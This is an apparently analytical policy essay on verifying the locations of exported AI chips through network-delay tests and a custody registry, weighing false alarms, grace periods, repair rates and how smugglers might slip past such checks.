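The impossible reading in the B200 test came from a wrong entry for the probe's location. No assumed maximum signal speed protects an honest chip from that kind of mistake. If BIS's records list a landmark in Singapore when it is in Kuala Lumpur, a chip in Cyberjaya could reply in 1 ms and appear to be within 100 km of Singapore.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) examines servers that network operators offer for public testing, and reports that timings disproved the stated location of at least one server at 9 of 18 providers. *Rooting Out Incorrect RIPE Atlas Probe Geolocations* (2024) describes a list of probes with impossible locations, which its researchers update so that owners can correct the locations.

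BIS could avoid much of this by installing its own landmarks, but the IAPS note suggests renting servers from cloud companies to save money. Somebody should then check where those servers are and have the landmarks time one another regularly. If chips belonging to many unrelated owners suddenly conflict with only one landmark, BIS should check that landmark first.

### A new route or a moved chip

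Suppose the GPU in Cyberjaya normally answers the landmarks in Kuala Lumpur, Penang and Singapore in 4, 5 and 5 ms. Then the Kuala Lumpur and Penang readings rise to 10 and 11 ms, while the Singapore reading stays at 5. The data centre's provider may have begun exchanging traffic in Singapore with the providers of the Kuala Lumpur and Penang landmarks, which would add about 6 ms to both readings. Or somebody may have moved the GPU to Singapore and given it a mediocre connection.

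The three readings can't settle this because all of them are possible from either place. Measuring for several days, as the IAPS note recommends before flagging a chip, would rule out temporary congestion but not a new route, which may last for years.

The time between readings is more useful. A provider can change a route in seconds, while moving a server means switching it off, driving or flying it somewhere and installing it again. If the GPU responded in 4 ms at 10:00 and in 10 ms at 10:05, it is almost certainly still in Cyberjaya. If the readings were instead two days apart and the GPU did not respond in between, BIS needs more information to determine whether it was moved.

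Comparing neighbouring chips can help distinguish a move from a network change. A new route should affect all the GPUs that share a connection, so if all 2,000 slow down together without going silent, the network is the likely cause. If only 80 slow down, the operator has probably moved them, or at least connected them differently. This comparison can't settle the question if the whole group went silent and came back slower. BIS could then check other companies' machines nearby. *Where's Waldo Library?* describes such a baseline, using three addresses near the library, each on a different network. If the other companies' machines have also slowed down, a regional cable fault is a good explanation. If they haven't, the operator may still have changed its own provider.

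Traceroute, a common network tool, can show where the extra distance comes from by listing the routers that a message passes through. If the GPU is still in Cyberjaya, the new route goes from Kuala Lumpur to Singapore and back to Cyberjaya. If the GPU has moved, the route ends in Singapore. The two lists differ mainly in their last few entries, which come from equipment close to the chip. The operator may control that equipment and could make it send false replies.

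Locating the routers is also error-prone. In Marques and Gasser's comparison, timings contradicted 3.9 per cent of IPinfo's locations for IPv4 routers and 21.3 per cent of those from MaxMind, another widely used database. A wrong entry could lead an investigator to place a Malaysian router in Singapore. Landmarks can check locations without relying on a database by timing the routers directly.

The internet provider can say whether and when it changed the route, and in which building the customer's line ends. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that providers could share such information and that chip users could report which provider they use, but they don't consider this sufficient on its own. An operator could keep its line in Cyberjaya and forward the landmark's messages from there to a GPU in Singapore. The provider's account would still be true, and the longer trip would look like an ordinary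 detour.

A smuggler could also wait for a real network disruption to move chips. If a damaged undersea cable slowed thousands of machines in Malaysia, a few slow servers from one company would attract little attention. But after the cable was repaired and the other machines returned to their usual response times, the smuggled servers would still be slow. When BIS accepts a cable fault as an explanation, it should keep the old baseline and time the chips again once the cable is working.

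## Chips in transit, storage and repair

A GPU in a crate has no power or network connection, so it can't take part in a timing test. Avellar and Grunewald warn that delay-based checks therefore give BIS little information about a chip between export and installation, and would miss a diversion in transit. In the IAPS example of the Tokyo chip, the chip first contacts a landmark only "upon deployment".

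The chip can't fill in this gap later either. When technicians switch it on, its first reply shows roughly where it is then, but not where it was during the previous month.

### One server from the factory to a resale

The Singapore company ordered 250 eight-GPU servers for Cyberjaya. Suppose BIS's registry lists one of them there from the day of the order, and a simple program flags any GPU that doesn't answer or answers from somewhere else. A few months after installation, the owner moves the server to Bangkok with BIS's permission. One of its GPUs later fails and goes back to Taiwan for repair. Finally, the owner sells the server to another company in the same Bangkok building.

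| Stage | What the paperwork shows | What the GPUs can attest | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory test in Taiwan | A sale, with Cyberjaya as the planned site | A region around Taipei | Wrong place |
| Export flight | An air waybill to Kuala Lumpur airport | Nothing | Missing |
| Malaysian customs | An import declaration | Nothing | Missing |
| Forwarder's warehouse | A receiving report | Nothing | Missing |
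| Installation | Cyberjaya | A region around Kuala Lumpur | None |
| Move to Bangkok | Cyberjaya, until somebody updates the entry | Nothing, then a region around Bangkok | Missing, then wrong place |
| Repair of one GPU | Perhaps only a warranty claim | Nothing, or a region around the repair centre | Missing or wrong place |
| Resale in Bangkok | The old owner, until somebody updates the entry | The same region as before | None |

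The program flags six of the eight stages, although all six may be lawful. It doesn't flag the resale, which may be illegal if BIS would have refused the buyer a licence.

The factory test produces the most alarming result. Server makers commonly run a new machine under heavy load before shipping it, to find faults. If the machine is online and has the necessary software, a landmark in Taipei might get a reply in 1 ms. That puts the GPU within 100 km of Taipei, which is about 3,200 km from Cyberjaya. If the reply takes 3 ms, the radius grows to 300 km and includes part of Fujian province in mainland China. It would look to BIS as if the chip were in the wrong country, possibly China, even though the server hasn't left the factory yet.

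Data-centre operators run similar tests. Google Cloud's *Proactive prevention* describes stress tests and long trial runs for newly arrived and repaired hardware before customers can use it. A server may therefore respond to landmarks for days before anyone records it as installed.

A reading from the test floor is useful because it links a chip's serial number to its cryptographic key before any reseller handles the server. BIS could avoid the factory problem by ignoring every chip until delivery, but it would lose this early link. With the link, BIS can recognise a GPU that disappears on the way to Malaysia and later sends a reading from somewhere else. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for international controls on AI computing, also calls for registering advanced chips when they are made.

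### Custody status and effective date

Two of the registry's fields can prevent these false alarms. One is the custody status (the recorded stage of a chip's life), whose options should also include "under test". The other is the effective date, when an entry becomes true. For each reading, BIS should use the entry with the latest effective date no later than the reading.

The server's record might show it under test near Taipei from 4 January 2027, in transit from 8 January, in storage at the airport warehouse from 11 January, and installed in Cyberjaya from 1 February. A reply from Taiwan on 5 January would then match the record, because the server wasn't due in Cyberjaya yet. BIS should expect no reply on 20 January, because the server would be in a warehouse. With these entries, the first four flags in the table disappear without any change to the measurements.

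These entries can also make a reading more informative. A stored GPU shouldn't respond at all, so if one declared to be in a crate at Kuala Lumpur airport responds to a landmark in Hong Kong within 2 ms, BIS has a strong reason to investigate.

The owner reports whether a chip is in transit, storage or repair. A company that has sold its GPUs to a smuggler can therefore record them as "in storage" and explain the missing location attestations for as long as BIS accepts the entry. Each status needs some evidence from another party, such as a carrier's waybill for transit or a warehouse receipt for storage.

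Someone also has to be responsible for the chip. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a chain of custody that records who is responsible for each advanced chip. If a chip goes missing, the latest holder in the chain is responsible. In a resale, the seller should remain responsible until the buyer confirms receipt. Otherwise a seller could escape responsibility by naming a shell company as the new holder.

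The IAPS implementation note also relies on reporting to cover periods when chips are legitimately offline. It would require reports of events such as resale and decommissioning, but sets no deadlines for submitting them.

### A move to Bangkok, day by day

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require at least 14 days' notice before any transfer of AI chips, even within a country. The treaty body would have to approve each transfer, and its inspectors could watch. These rules are much stricter than anything in US export law, but 14 days is a reasonable notice period for the server's move from Cyberjaya to Bangkok.

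| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The owner files a transfer notice listing the eight GPUs, the new site, the departure date and an arrival date of 25 March |
| 15 March | The GPUs answer from Cyberjaya for the last time, and their status changes to "in transit" |
| 25 March | The ten-day shipping period ends and a 14-day grace period begins |
| 8 April | The first attestation from Bangkok is due |

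The grace period allows time for customs delays, unpacking, installation and testing. BIS expects no reply between 15 March and 8 April, so it does not flag missing replies during those 24 days.

Suppose the GPUs respond to a landmark in Bangkok in 2 ms on 2 April. They must then be within 200 km of it, which rules out Malaysia and China. The owner files the new entry on 6 April, with the status "installed" and an effective date of 1 April. A program that still expected the GPUs in Cyberjaya would have reported a conflict for those four days. With the transfer notice on file, BIS can see that the GPUs have reached their destination and wait for the owner to file the entry.

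The paperwork needs its own deadline, perhaps seven days after the effective date. Without one, an owner could leave a chip listed as "in transit" long after installing it. BIS also has to be careful about accepting late filings. Suppose there had been no transfer notice, and the GPUs' attestations had shown them in Bangkok while the registry still listed them in Cyberjaya. After BIS asked about the mismatch, the owner could file a transfer with an effective date in the previous month, and the two records would then agree.

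The registry should therefore keep the filing date as well as the effective date. When an owner files an entry after a flag, BIS should ask for the waybill before closing the case, since an honest owner who forgot to file the form will usually have one.

Suppose Thai customs holds the server until 12 April. The deadline passes, and BIS flags eight GPUs that are lawfully held in customs. The owner could prevent this false alarm by reporting the delay and asking for more time before 8 April, with a customs reference number that BIS can check.

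If a smuggler had sent the server to Shenzhen instead, BIS would see the same missing replies from eight GPUs on 9 April. These give BIS a reason to ask where the server is, and the customs reference number helps distinguish the two cases.

### How long the grace period should be

A longer grace period gives a smuggler more time before anybody asks questions, while a shorter one flags more honest owners with slow shipments. A simple model gives an idea of the sizes involved. Suppose lawful GPUs first answer an average of five days after their planned arrival date, and the chance of a longer delay falls off exponentially. The share of lawful shipments that miss the deadline is then

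share flagged = e^(−grace period ÷ 5)

with the grace period in days. The table adds a ten-day shipping period to get the total time unseen. Its last column shows how many GPUs could be unseen at once if a company received 150 a day, which is roughly Megaspeed's average between its founding in 2023 and November 2025.

| Grace period | Lawful shipments flagged per 1,000 | Total time unseen | GPUs unseen at once |
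|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 247 | 17 days | 2,550 |
| 14 days | 61 | 24 days | 3,600 |
| 30 days | 2 | 40 days | 6,000 |

Extending the period from 14 to 30 days removes nearly all the false alarms in this model, but also lets the company keep another 2,400 GPUs out of sight at any time. The five-day average is only an assumption, and real delays are probably less regular. Most shipments might arrive on time while a few wait months for a missing document, in which case a 30-day period would flag more than two in 1,000.

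A single grace period for every shipment would be a poor choice, because trucking chips across Kuala Lumpur takes a day or two plus installation time, while flying them through two customs offices takes longer. BIS could use carriers' records to set a standard period for each route and give extensions only to owners who can document a delay. This would keep most grace periods short without penalizing owners for customs delays.

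An owner might also try to renew the unseen period by filing another transfer notice just before each deadline. The notices would show the server moving from Cyberjaya to Bangkok, Jakarta and back to Cyberjaya while it was running in Shenzhen. BIS can prevent this by requiring a reply from each destination before it accepts the next notice.

### Repairs and replacements

The replacement rate of 0.45 per cent a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite comes from Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, who studied 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in Delta, a system at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four of the 448 A100s in 895 days, and two of the 608 newer H100s in 146 days. That makes six replacements in 11.7 million GPU hours, or about 1,336 GPU-years:

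6 ÷ 1,336 ≈ 0.45 per cent a year

At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would need about 450 replacements a year, and the 2,000 in Cyberjaya would need nine. But six replacements are too few for a precise estimate. Allowing for chance alone, the 95 per cent range is about 0.16 to 0.98 per cent, or about 160 to 980 GPUs a year in the larger fleet. The H100s alone had a rate of about 0.82 per cent, based on only two replacements.

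The study may also understate the replacement rate for a new commercial data centre, because it counts replacements only from the start of regular operation. During Delta's earlier trial period, when staff were also replacing hardware, errors occurred about ten times as often. Delta's GPUs also averaged only 41 to 51 per cent utilisation, and a company training AI models might use its GPUs more heavily.

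Faults that don't lead to a replacement are far more common. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to whole servers, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs in 12,500 servers would have between 250 and 625 failures a month. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day during a long training run on about 32,000 GPUs, with hardware causing 78 per cent of the interruptions. At that rate, 12,500 servers would have about 29 interruptions a day.

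Most of these faults should never reach the registry. In the Delta study, a failed server was back in service after an average of 0.9 hours if it had A100s and 2.2 hours if it had H100s, although one recovery took 19 hours. BIS could reasonably ask for a change of status only when a GPU leaves the building or is likely to stay off for more than a few days. (Prolonged silence from an installed chip that nobody has reported as broken is a separate signal.)

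Replacing a GPU does need an entry, because the new one has a different key. Without an update, BIS would see one GPU go missing and an unknown one respond from the same rack. The owner should record the old GPU as "under repair", with the repair centre's address, and the new one as "installed". If the repair centre in Taiwan then tests the old GPU, its reply from there won't cause another alarm.

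An owner could also divert working GPUs by reporting them as broken and then selling them. The draft superintelligence treaty addresses this by treating broken, surplus and retired chips as functional until the treaty body has had their destruction certified. BIS could at least keep the keys of retired chips on file, so that it can recognize a chip that attests its location after its owner has reported it as scrap.

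It could also compare owners' claims with normal replacement rates. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs retired 5,000 in a year, its replacement rate would be about five times the upper end of the Delta range. A faulty production batch or a flood might explain this, but the operator should be able to document it.

### The stockpile in Hong Kong

Some chips stay in storage much longer than any ordinary grace period allows. About 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips are waiting in Hong Kong for shipment to mainland China, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. The US government allows such sales to approved customers, but the Chinese government has not approved large-scale imports because it wants to limit China's reliance on American technology. It has let in some chips,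 including about 10,000 for each of several large internet companies.

Most of this storage is probably lawful. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites records released by a House committee showing that the Commerce Department cleared the sale of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies in the six months to May 2026. These approvals would cover the stockpile if most of the approved chips were H200s. But the Reuters report doesn't identify the chips' owners, give their time in storage, or establish that all of them are licensed. Three people also told Reuters that small quantities had reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes.

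If each chip had a declared site on the mainland and a 30-day grace period, BIS could receive 600,000 flags. A longer deadline wouldn't help much, since nobody knows when Beijing will decide. Chips in this position need the status "in storage", with the warehouse's address and no date for a first attestation. The holder could confirm the serial numbers every month instead.

A monthly statement may not be enough on its own, because the chips sell for so much across the border. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. One per cent of the stockpile is 6,000 chips, enough to fill 750 such servers, which would sell for about 4.5 billion yuan at that price.

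BIS wouldn't have to test all 600,000 to notice a loss of that size. It could choose serial numbers at random and ask the holder to connect those chips to a test server within a day or two. If one per cent of the chips were missing, the chance that a sample of 300 would include at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

*Domestic frontier AI regulation* also favours random audits, on the grounds that a data centre able to train a frontier model needs many chips, so a sample would probably reveal a large diversion.

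The test would prove that the holder could still produce the chips, but it would give little evidence of which side of the border they were on. Hong Kong is next to Shenzhen, so using a landmark to tell the two cities apart would be as hard as it is with Singapore and Johor Bahru. A holder who had moved the chips to a warehouse in Shenzhen could connect the sample there and pass.

### Trackers in selected shipments

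Location trackers work while chips are still in their crates. US authorities secretly placed trackers in selected shipments that they considered at high risk of illegal diversion to China, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control*. Two people with direct knowledge described the practice, which applied only to shipments under investigation. Reuters couldn't determine how many shipments had trackers or which agencies took part, though it named BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI as possibilities.

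A tracker has its own battery and doesn't need the GPUs to be running, so it can show weeks before the first attestation is due that a crate addressed to Malaysia has gone on to Hong Kong. But it shows only its own position, and a smuggler who finds it can leave it in a warehouse in Kuala Lumpur or put it on a different truck. Smugglers also often repack servers to relabel them, which might separate the servers from the tracker by accident.

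Secret trackers would also be hard to use for every shipment. *Reason* notes that the authorities need a warrant or the company's consent. American agents would probably need help from the server maker or a foreign government to reach servers that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia.

For routine shipments, BIS could make an openly declared tracker a condition of the export licence, which would resolve the question of consent. Smugglers would know about the tracker, but to divert the servers they would have to send it along the declared route without them, and then explain why the GPUs never responded. In the Cyberjaya example, the tracker would show the crate reaching the data centre in late January, and the GPUs' first responses from there on 1 February would show that they had arrived with it.

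## How many flags would be false

Most of the chips a regulator checks will probably be where their owners say they are. Even if the check wrongly flags only a few per cent of these, false alarms can outnumber the diverted chips it finds. The proportion of flags that are false depends on the base rate, which is the share of checked chips that have been diverted.

### How many chips smugglers take

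Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved about 466,000 AI chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 211,000 to 1.1 million. Those chips have as much computing power as 660,000 H100s (290,000 to 1.6 million), because many of them are newer and faster than the H100.

The estimate blends two calculations. The first starts with chips leaving the legal supply chain. Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, about 157,000 in all, and discounted the total because some allegations may be wrong and some chips may never have reached China. It then scaled the result up to account for undetected cases. The second starts with the grey market inside China. It multiplies the likely number of sellers in 2024, 38 to 150, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, 204 to 12,000, and adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The first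 method gives a median equivalent to 530,000 H100s, and the second gives 700,000.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes many times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random each time. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy large lots directly from server builders or chip designers, and re-export some of the chips.

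Epoch AI's median for the same year, 169,000, is similar to CNAS's estimate, but the two could share the same mistakes because Epoch AI modelled its grey-market calculation on CNAS's work. A third estimate, from the publication ChinaTalk, used the CNAS figure for 2024 as its starting point.

The true number is unknown because the evidence comes from smuggling that somebody noticed. Feldgoise compared smuggling to an iceberg in the interview with Tavenner, and said it matters a great deal whether 50 or 90 per cent is under water. Epoch AI's median assumption is that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its main text gives a range of 10 to 80 per cent, though a footnote puts the top at 60. For every 100,000 smuggled chips that investigators know about, the total would be a million at a 10 per cent detection rate and 125,000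 at 80 per cent.

Counts from documents have the same problem. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, writes that its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips, partly because it examined only six months of government records. CNAS (2023) gave a much lower estimate, expecting smugglers to get hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or plausibly a few thousand. Smuggling probably did grow after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, but some of the difference must come from reporting that wasn't available when CNAS made its estimate.

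### The share among checked chips

The base rate also depends on which chips are counted. According to Epoch AI, smuggled chips made up roughly 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. But BIS would have no reason to run export checks on chips in the United States, where 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. If all the smuggled chips are in the other 28 per cent, they make up about 11 per cent of it. This figure is rough because the two numbers cover different periods and the 28 per cent includes chips that China makes itself.

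The share of diverted chips could be much lower among chips that answer a landmark than among all chips. Smugglers moved hundreds of thousands of chips before any general location check existed, and they have no reason to enrol those chips now. The share would also vary by place. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that random return requests could begin in a few high-risk countries, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia, where BIS would presumably find more diverted chips per request than in Norway. A regulator could reasonably plan for a share anywhere from well under 1 per cent to more than 10 per cent.

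### One million chips and one test

Suppose that BIS tests one million chips, under these assumptions:

- Smugglers have diverted 1 per cent of the chips, or 10,000.
- The test flags 90 per cent of the diverted chips.
- It also flags 5 per cent of the 990,000 honest ones.

None of these figures was measured on real AI chips. The 5 per cent is close to the failure rate that Sheng and colleagues found for honest devices in the United States, using 450 landmarks and a limit of 1,000 km.

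The test flags 9,000 diverted chips and 49,500 honest ones. The share of flags that are true is

9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 49,500) ≈ 15 per cent

If one chip in every hundred has been diverted, and the test is right about 95 per cent of honest chips and 90 per cent of diverted ones, about 85 per cent of the flags are false. The flags are still useful, because an inspector would find about 15 diverted chips in every hundred flagged ones, compared with one in every hundred picked at random.

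The share of flags that are true depends heavily on how many chips smugglers have diverted. With the same test, only 2 per cent of flags would be true if they had diverted one chip in a thousand, but 67 per cent would be if they had diverted one in ten. The share also depends on how much precision the regulator demands. Sheng and colleagues could place only about 45 per cent of honest devices within 100 km of their claimed locations. If BIS flagged the other 55 per cent in the million-chip example, it would raise 544,500 false flags, and fewer than 2 per cent of all flags would be true.

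False flags would do more harm if they had automatic consequences. The IAPS implementation note suggests that chips could slow down or switch themselves off after failing location checks, though only once the system has been thoroughly validated. If a single failure disabled a chip, the test in the example would disable 49,500 honest chips along with 9,000 diverted ones.

### Testing the same chip again

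IAPS wants the system to compare readings over hours or days and flag a chip only if it shows a consistent pattern of suspicious ones. Suppose BIS requires three failures in a row. If the tests are independent, meaning that failing one makes a chip no more likely to fail the next, the numbers become

diverted chips flagged = 10,000 × 0.9³ = 7,290

honest chips flagged = 990,000 × 0.05³ ≈ 124

More than 98 per cent of the flags are now true. BIS misses another 1,710 diverted chips but gets rid of nearly all the false alarms.

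It is reasonable to assume that a chip's test failures are independent if brief network congestion causes them, but not if the chip's messages always take an indirect route. Suppose that 1 per cent of the honest chips, or 9,900, have permanently slow routes and fail every test. If the overall failure rate for honest chips is still 5 per cent, the others fail about 4 per cent of their tests, and about 65 of them fail three in a row. BIS then gets about 9,965 false flags, and only about 42 per cent of all flags are true.

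| Rule | Diverted chips flagged | Honest chips flagged | Flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| One failure | 9,000 | 49,500 | 15% |
| Three failures, all independent | 7,290 | 124 | 98% |
| Three failures, with 9,900 honest chips always failing | 7,290 | 9,965 | 42% |
| Ten failures, with 9,900 honest chips always failing | 3,487 | 9,900 | 26% |

Requiring more failures before flagging a chip eventually makes the flags less reliable. By the tenth test, about two-thirds of the diverted chips have passed at least once and so avoid a flag, while every chip on a slow route has failed all ten.

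The figures for diverted chips also assume that the tests are independent, so that each diverted chip has a fresh 10 per cent chance of slipping through each time. It may be more realistic to suppose that a tenth of the diverted chips belong to smugglers who can beat the test every time, and that the rest always fail. BIS would then keep all 9,000 true flags however often it repeated the test, and about 47 per cent of its flags would be true after three tests. But no number of repetitions would catch the other 1,000 chips. IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues of attacks that could shift a machine's apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 per cent chance of avoiding detection. Anyone who went to the trouble of building such a system would presumably leave it running.

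The tests also have to be sufficiently independent. Three failed readings within a minute, or from three landmarks that depend on the same cable out of the data centre, would count as three failures but provide little more evidence than one.

### Recalibrating a slow site

Repeating the measurements removes temporary noise, but a persistent error needs a correction for the specific site, because one for the whole country would usually be too coarse. *Internet Location Verification* (2018) describes an analysis of 19 million round-trip times in which Landa and colleagues could predict delays to within about 22 ms from the distance between two machines, their countries and the broad blocks of internet addresses they used. An error of 22 ms shifts a distance bound by 2,200 km, about the distance from Cyberjaya to Hanoi.

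For a site correction, BIS could have an inspector confirm that a reference machine is in the building, then time it from every landmark for a few weeks. If the machine's fastest replies to Kuala Lumpur are always 6 ms slower than normal, BIS can allow 6 ms for the other chips in the building. The IAPS note recommends updating calibration regularly, and a site correction would also need regular updates because the provider may later fix the detour.

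BIS shouldn't base its correction for a site's normal delay on the chips it is trying to check. Suppose a company declares 2,000 GPUs in Cyberjaya but has run them in Shenzhen from the start. They will respond slowly in every test, and if BIS treated that delay as normal for the site, it would clear all of them.

Even a properly measured allowance weakens the check, since 6 ms lets a chip with a direct connection be 600 km farther away without being flagged. That is tolerable in Cyberjaya but would make the check useless in Gdansk. If BIS could correct for every slow route in the million-chip example without missing any more diverted chips, about 99 per cent of the flags would be true after three tests. In practice, some sites near borders would stay on the list.

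### One cause behind thousands of flags

The 9,900 chips on slow routes would be clustered, perhaps in five data centres with about 2,000 chips each. BIS would need 9,900 letters to ask about each chip separately, but if it grouped the flags by facility, it would have only five questions to ask, all about network connections.

Internet measurements show the same kind of clustering. Ye and colleagues used their timings to look for impossible locations in two commercial address databases. Three networks of 256 addresses each dominated the errors in one of them, IPinfo. It placed all three roughly 800 km farther away than the reply times allowed. Someone checking the addresses one by one could have investigated the same three problems hundreds of times.

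Grouping flags by facility shows whether a whole building is slow, and grouping them by owner shows whether the problem is limited to one company. Grouping by shipment can reveal problems that the other two groupings would not. Suppose 400 GPUs left the factory together and went to six data centres, and those 400 fail while other chips at all six sites pass. No single slow route explains that. A clerk may have linked the wrong keys to the whole batch, or a distributor may have diverted the shipment and filed six false addresses.

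NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence already lets operators view their machines by compute zone, so a first grouping by site wouldn't need new software. BIS would still need the registry for shipments, and it would have to compare flags from different operators to notice that a whole building was slow.

A large group of flags can still indicate diversion, because chips are also diverted in large groups. The Super Micro case and the GPUs missing at Megaspeed account for about 130,000 of the 157,000 chips in Epoch AI's list. Grouping flags reduces the number of questions BIS has to ask, but somebody still has to check the answers. An operator who blames a slow route should be able to point to a reference machine, or a neighbour, with the same delay.

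Comparing neighbours also makes small anomalies easier to see. In a data centre with 2,000 honest chips and a normal connection, about 80 would fail any one test at the 4 per cent rate. If the failures were independent, the expected number failing three times in a row would be

2,000 × 0.04³ ≈ 0.13

Five such chips would therefore stand out, although five flags would be lost among the thousands from a slow site elsewhere. BIS should first check whether the five are in the same server, since one overloaded processor could delay all of them. Semiconductor Engineering describes machines that monitor their neighbours, and BIS could also check records from such a group, which might show whether the five had been disconnected.

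### Small diversions inside large groups

Grouping can also hide theft. Suppose BIS ignores a site unless at least 5 per cent of its chips are flagged after three tests. An operator with 2,000 GPUs at a site could sell 99 of them and still be ignored, and a company with 50 such sites could sell almost 5,000.

Epoch AI's cases range from six chips, handled by a college student, to about 80,000. Epoch AI also infers from 2024 newspaper reports that much of the grey market was small-scale, with many sellers offering dozens of chips each. Smugglers already have reasons to keep their orders small. One broker's order for 2,400 chips, worth $120 million, was large enough to trigger a mandatory on-site inspection by Nvidia staff.

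Chips moved abroad are even easier to hide at a slow site. If BIS has accepted a bad route as the explanation for 2,000 flags, nobody may notice that 80 of the chips are slow because they are in another country. BIS can reduce this risk by applying the site correction to each chip separately and keeping open any flag that the correction doesn't explain. Chips slower than their neighbours should then stay flagged.

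BIS could also ask to see a random sample of chips from groups whose flags it has closed. If 80 of 2,000 chips were missing, a sample of 75 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If only six were missing, that chance would fall to about 20 per cent. BIS may decide this is good enough, given that its main targets are large smuggling rings, but many six-chip diversions could add up without producing a suspicious group.

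### Error rates that nobody has published

The million-chip example depends on three percentages that no public test has measured for deployed AI chips: the share of correctly declared chips that would fail a check in ordinary commercial data centres, the share that would keep failing, and the share of diverted chips that a check would catch. IAPS writes that accuracy in permitted countries "requires empirical validation".

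The political argument has mostly been about whether location checks are possible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately said that of course the company could meet them. Both statements could be fair, because Nvidia may be able to build a system that works on most chips without knowing whether it would wrongly flag 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent of the chips that are at their declared sites.

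A pilot at data centres that inspectors have visited could measure the first failure rate fairly quickly. Persistent failures are harder to measure because they depend on the site, so testing thousands of chips in one building reveals little about the next. If BIS tested 30 randomly chosen sites and found no permanently slow route, the true share of slow sites could be as high as about 10 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. BIS would need to test about 300 such sites and find no slow ones to be equally confident that the share was below 1 per cent.

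BIS could measure how many diverted chips the check catches by giving some of the test chips false addresses, much as Sheng and colleagues did with devices outside the United States. It should also hire people to try to fool the check, since a chip that only has a wrong address on file is much easier to catch than one whose owner is disguising its location.

Mistakes in the registry, such as an office address entered as the site, need to be counted separately from measurement errors, because repeating the measurement will only confirm the disagreement. Nobody knows how common such mistakes would be, because the registry doesn't exist yet.

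## Which mismatches should trigger an inquiry, and what follows

When the eight GPUs bound for Bangkok miss their deadline of 8 April, BIS knows only that they haven't responded. The server may be held at Thai customs or in the hands of a smuggler. BIS's next step should depend on how strong the evidence is and how much trouble a mistake would cause an honest owner.

### From a flag to a finding

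A program produces a flag after comparing two records or finding one missing. In an inquiry, BIS asks for an explanation, usually from the owner but sometimes from the exporter or a carrier. In an inspection, somebody examines the equipment. A finding of violation is a legal conclusion that a particular party broke a particular rule. BIS must first charge that party, which can contest the charge before an administrative law judge. Criminal cases go to the Justice Department, which must prove that the defendant acted wilfully.

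BIS needs more than a location reading to make a finding. Suppose a GPU with a declared site in Cyberjaya answers a landmark in Hong Kong in 3 ms. The filing is wrong, but BIS doesn't yet know who moved the GPU or when. It also has to check whether the GPU had an authorisation for China.

Supporters of location checks mostly want them as a source of leads. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that the checks would help regulators identify suspicious activity and focus their limited resources on it. Penalties should therefore wait until an inquiry reaches a finding. Before then, BIS could reasonably take milder, reversible steps, such as holding a pending licence application from the chips' owner until the owner replies.

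### Four results and four responses

The scheme below combines the idea from IAPS of flagging persistent patterns with the follow-up checks that Avellar and Grunewald propose. No regulator uses it, and the time limits are only suggestions. An undetermined result means the chip could still be at the declared site, while a conflict rules that site out.

| Result | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
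| One undetermined result | Measure again at other hours and from other landmarks | One week |
| Undetermined results for 30 days, or no reply after the grace period | Ask the owner for an explanation | 14 days to answer |
| A conflict, with the whole region in permitted countries | Ask for a corrected filing and proof of the move, then check the authorisation | 7 days to answer |
| Repeated conflicts, with prohibited territory in the region | Open an urgent inquiry | Same day |

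A retest takes almost no work and the owner needn't know about it, but a letter can take someone an afternoon. In the example with one million chips, acting on every failure produced 58,500 flags, most of them false. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill would create work for ten full-time BIS employees. If those ten did nothing but handle flags, each would have 5,850 cases, or about 25 every working day for a year. Requiring three failures would cut the number of flags to about 17,000, and sending one letter per building would make the workload manageable.

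Thirty days should be long enough for most temporary faults to clear. The first letter should ask which network provider the data centre uses, when it last changed a route, and whether a reference machine in the building has the same delay. At a site like Gdansk, where the readings may never rule out Russia, BIS should confirm the location by another kind of check and repeat it perhaps once a year, since monthly letters would get the same answer every time.

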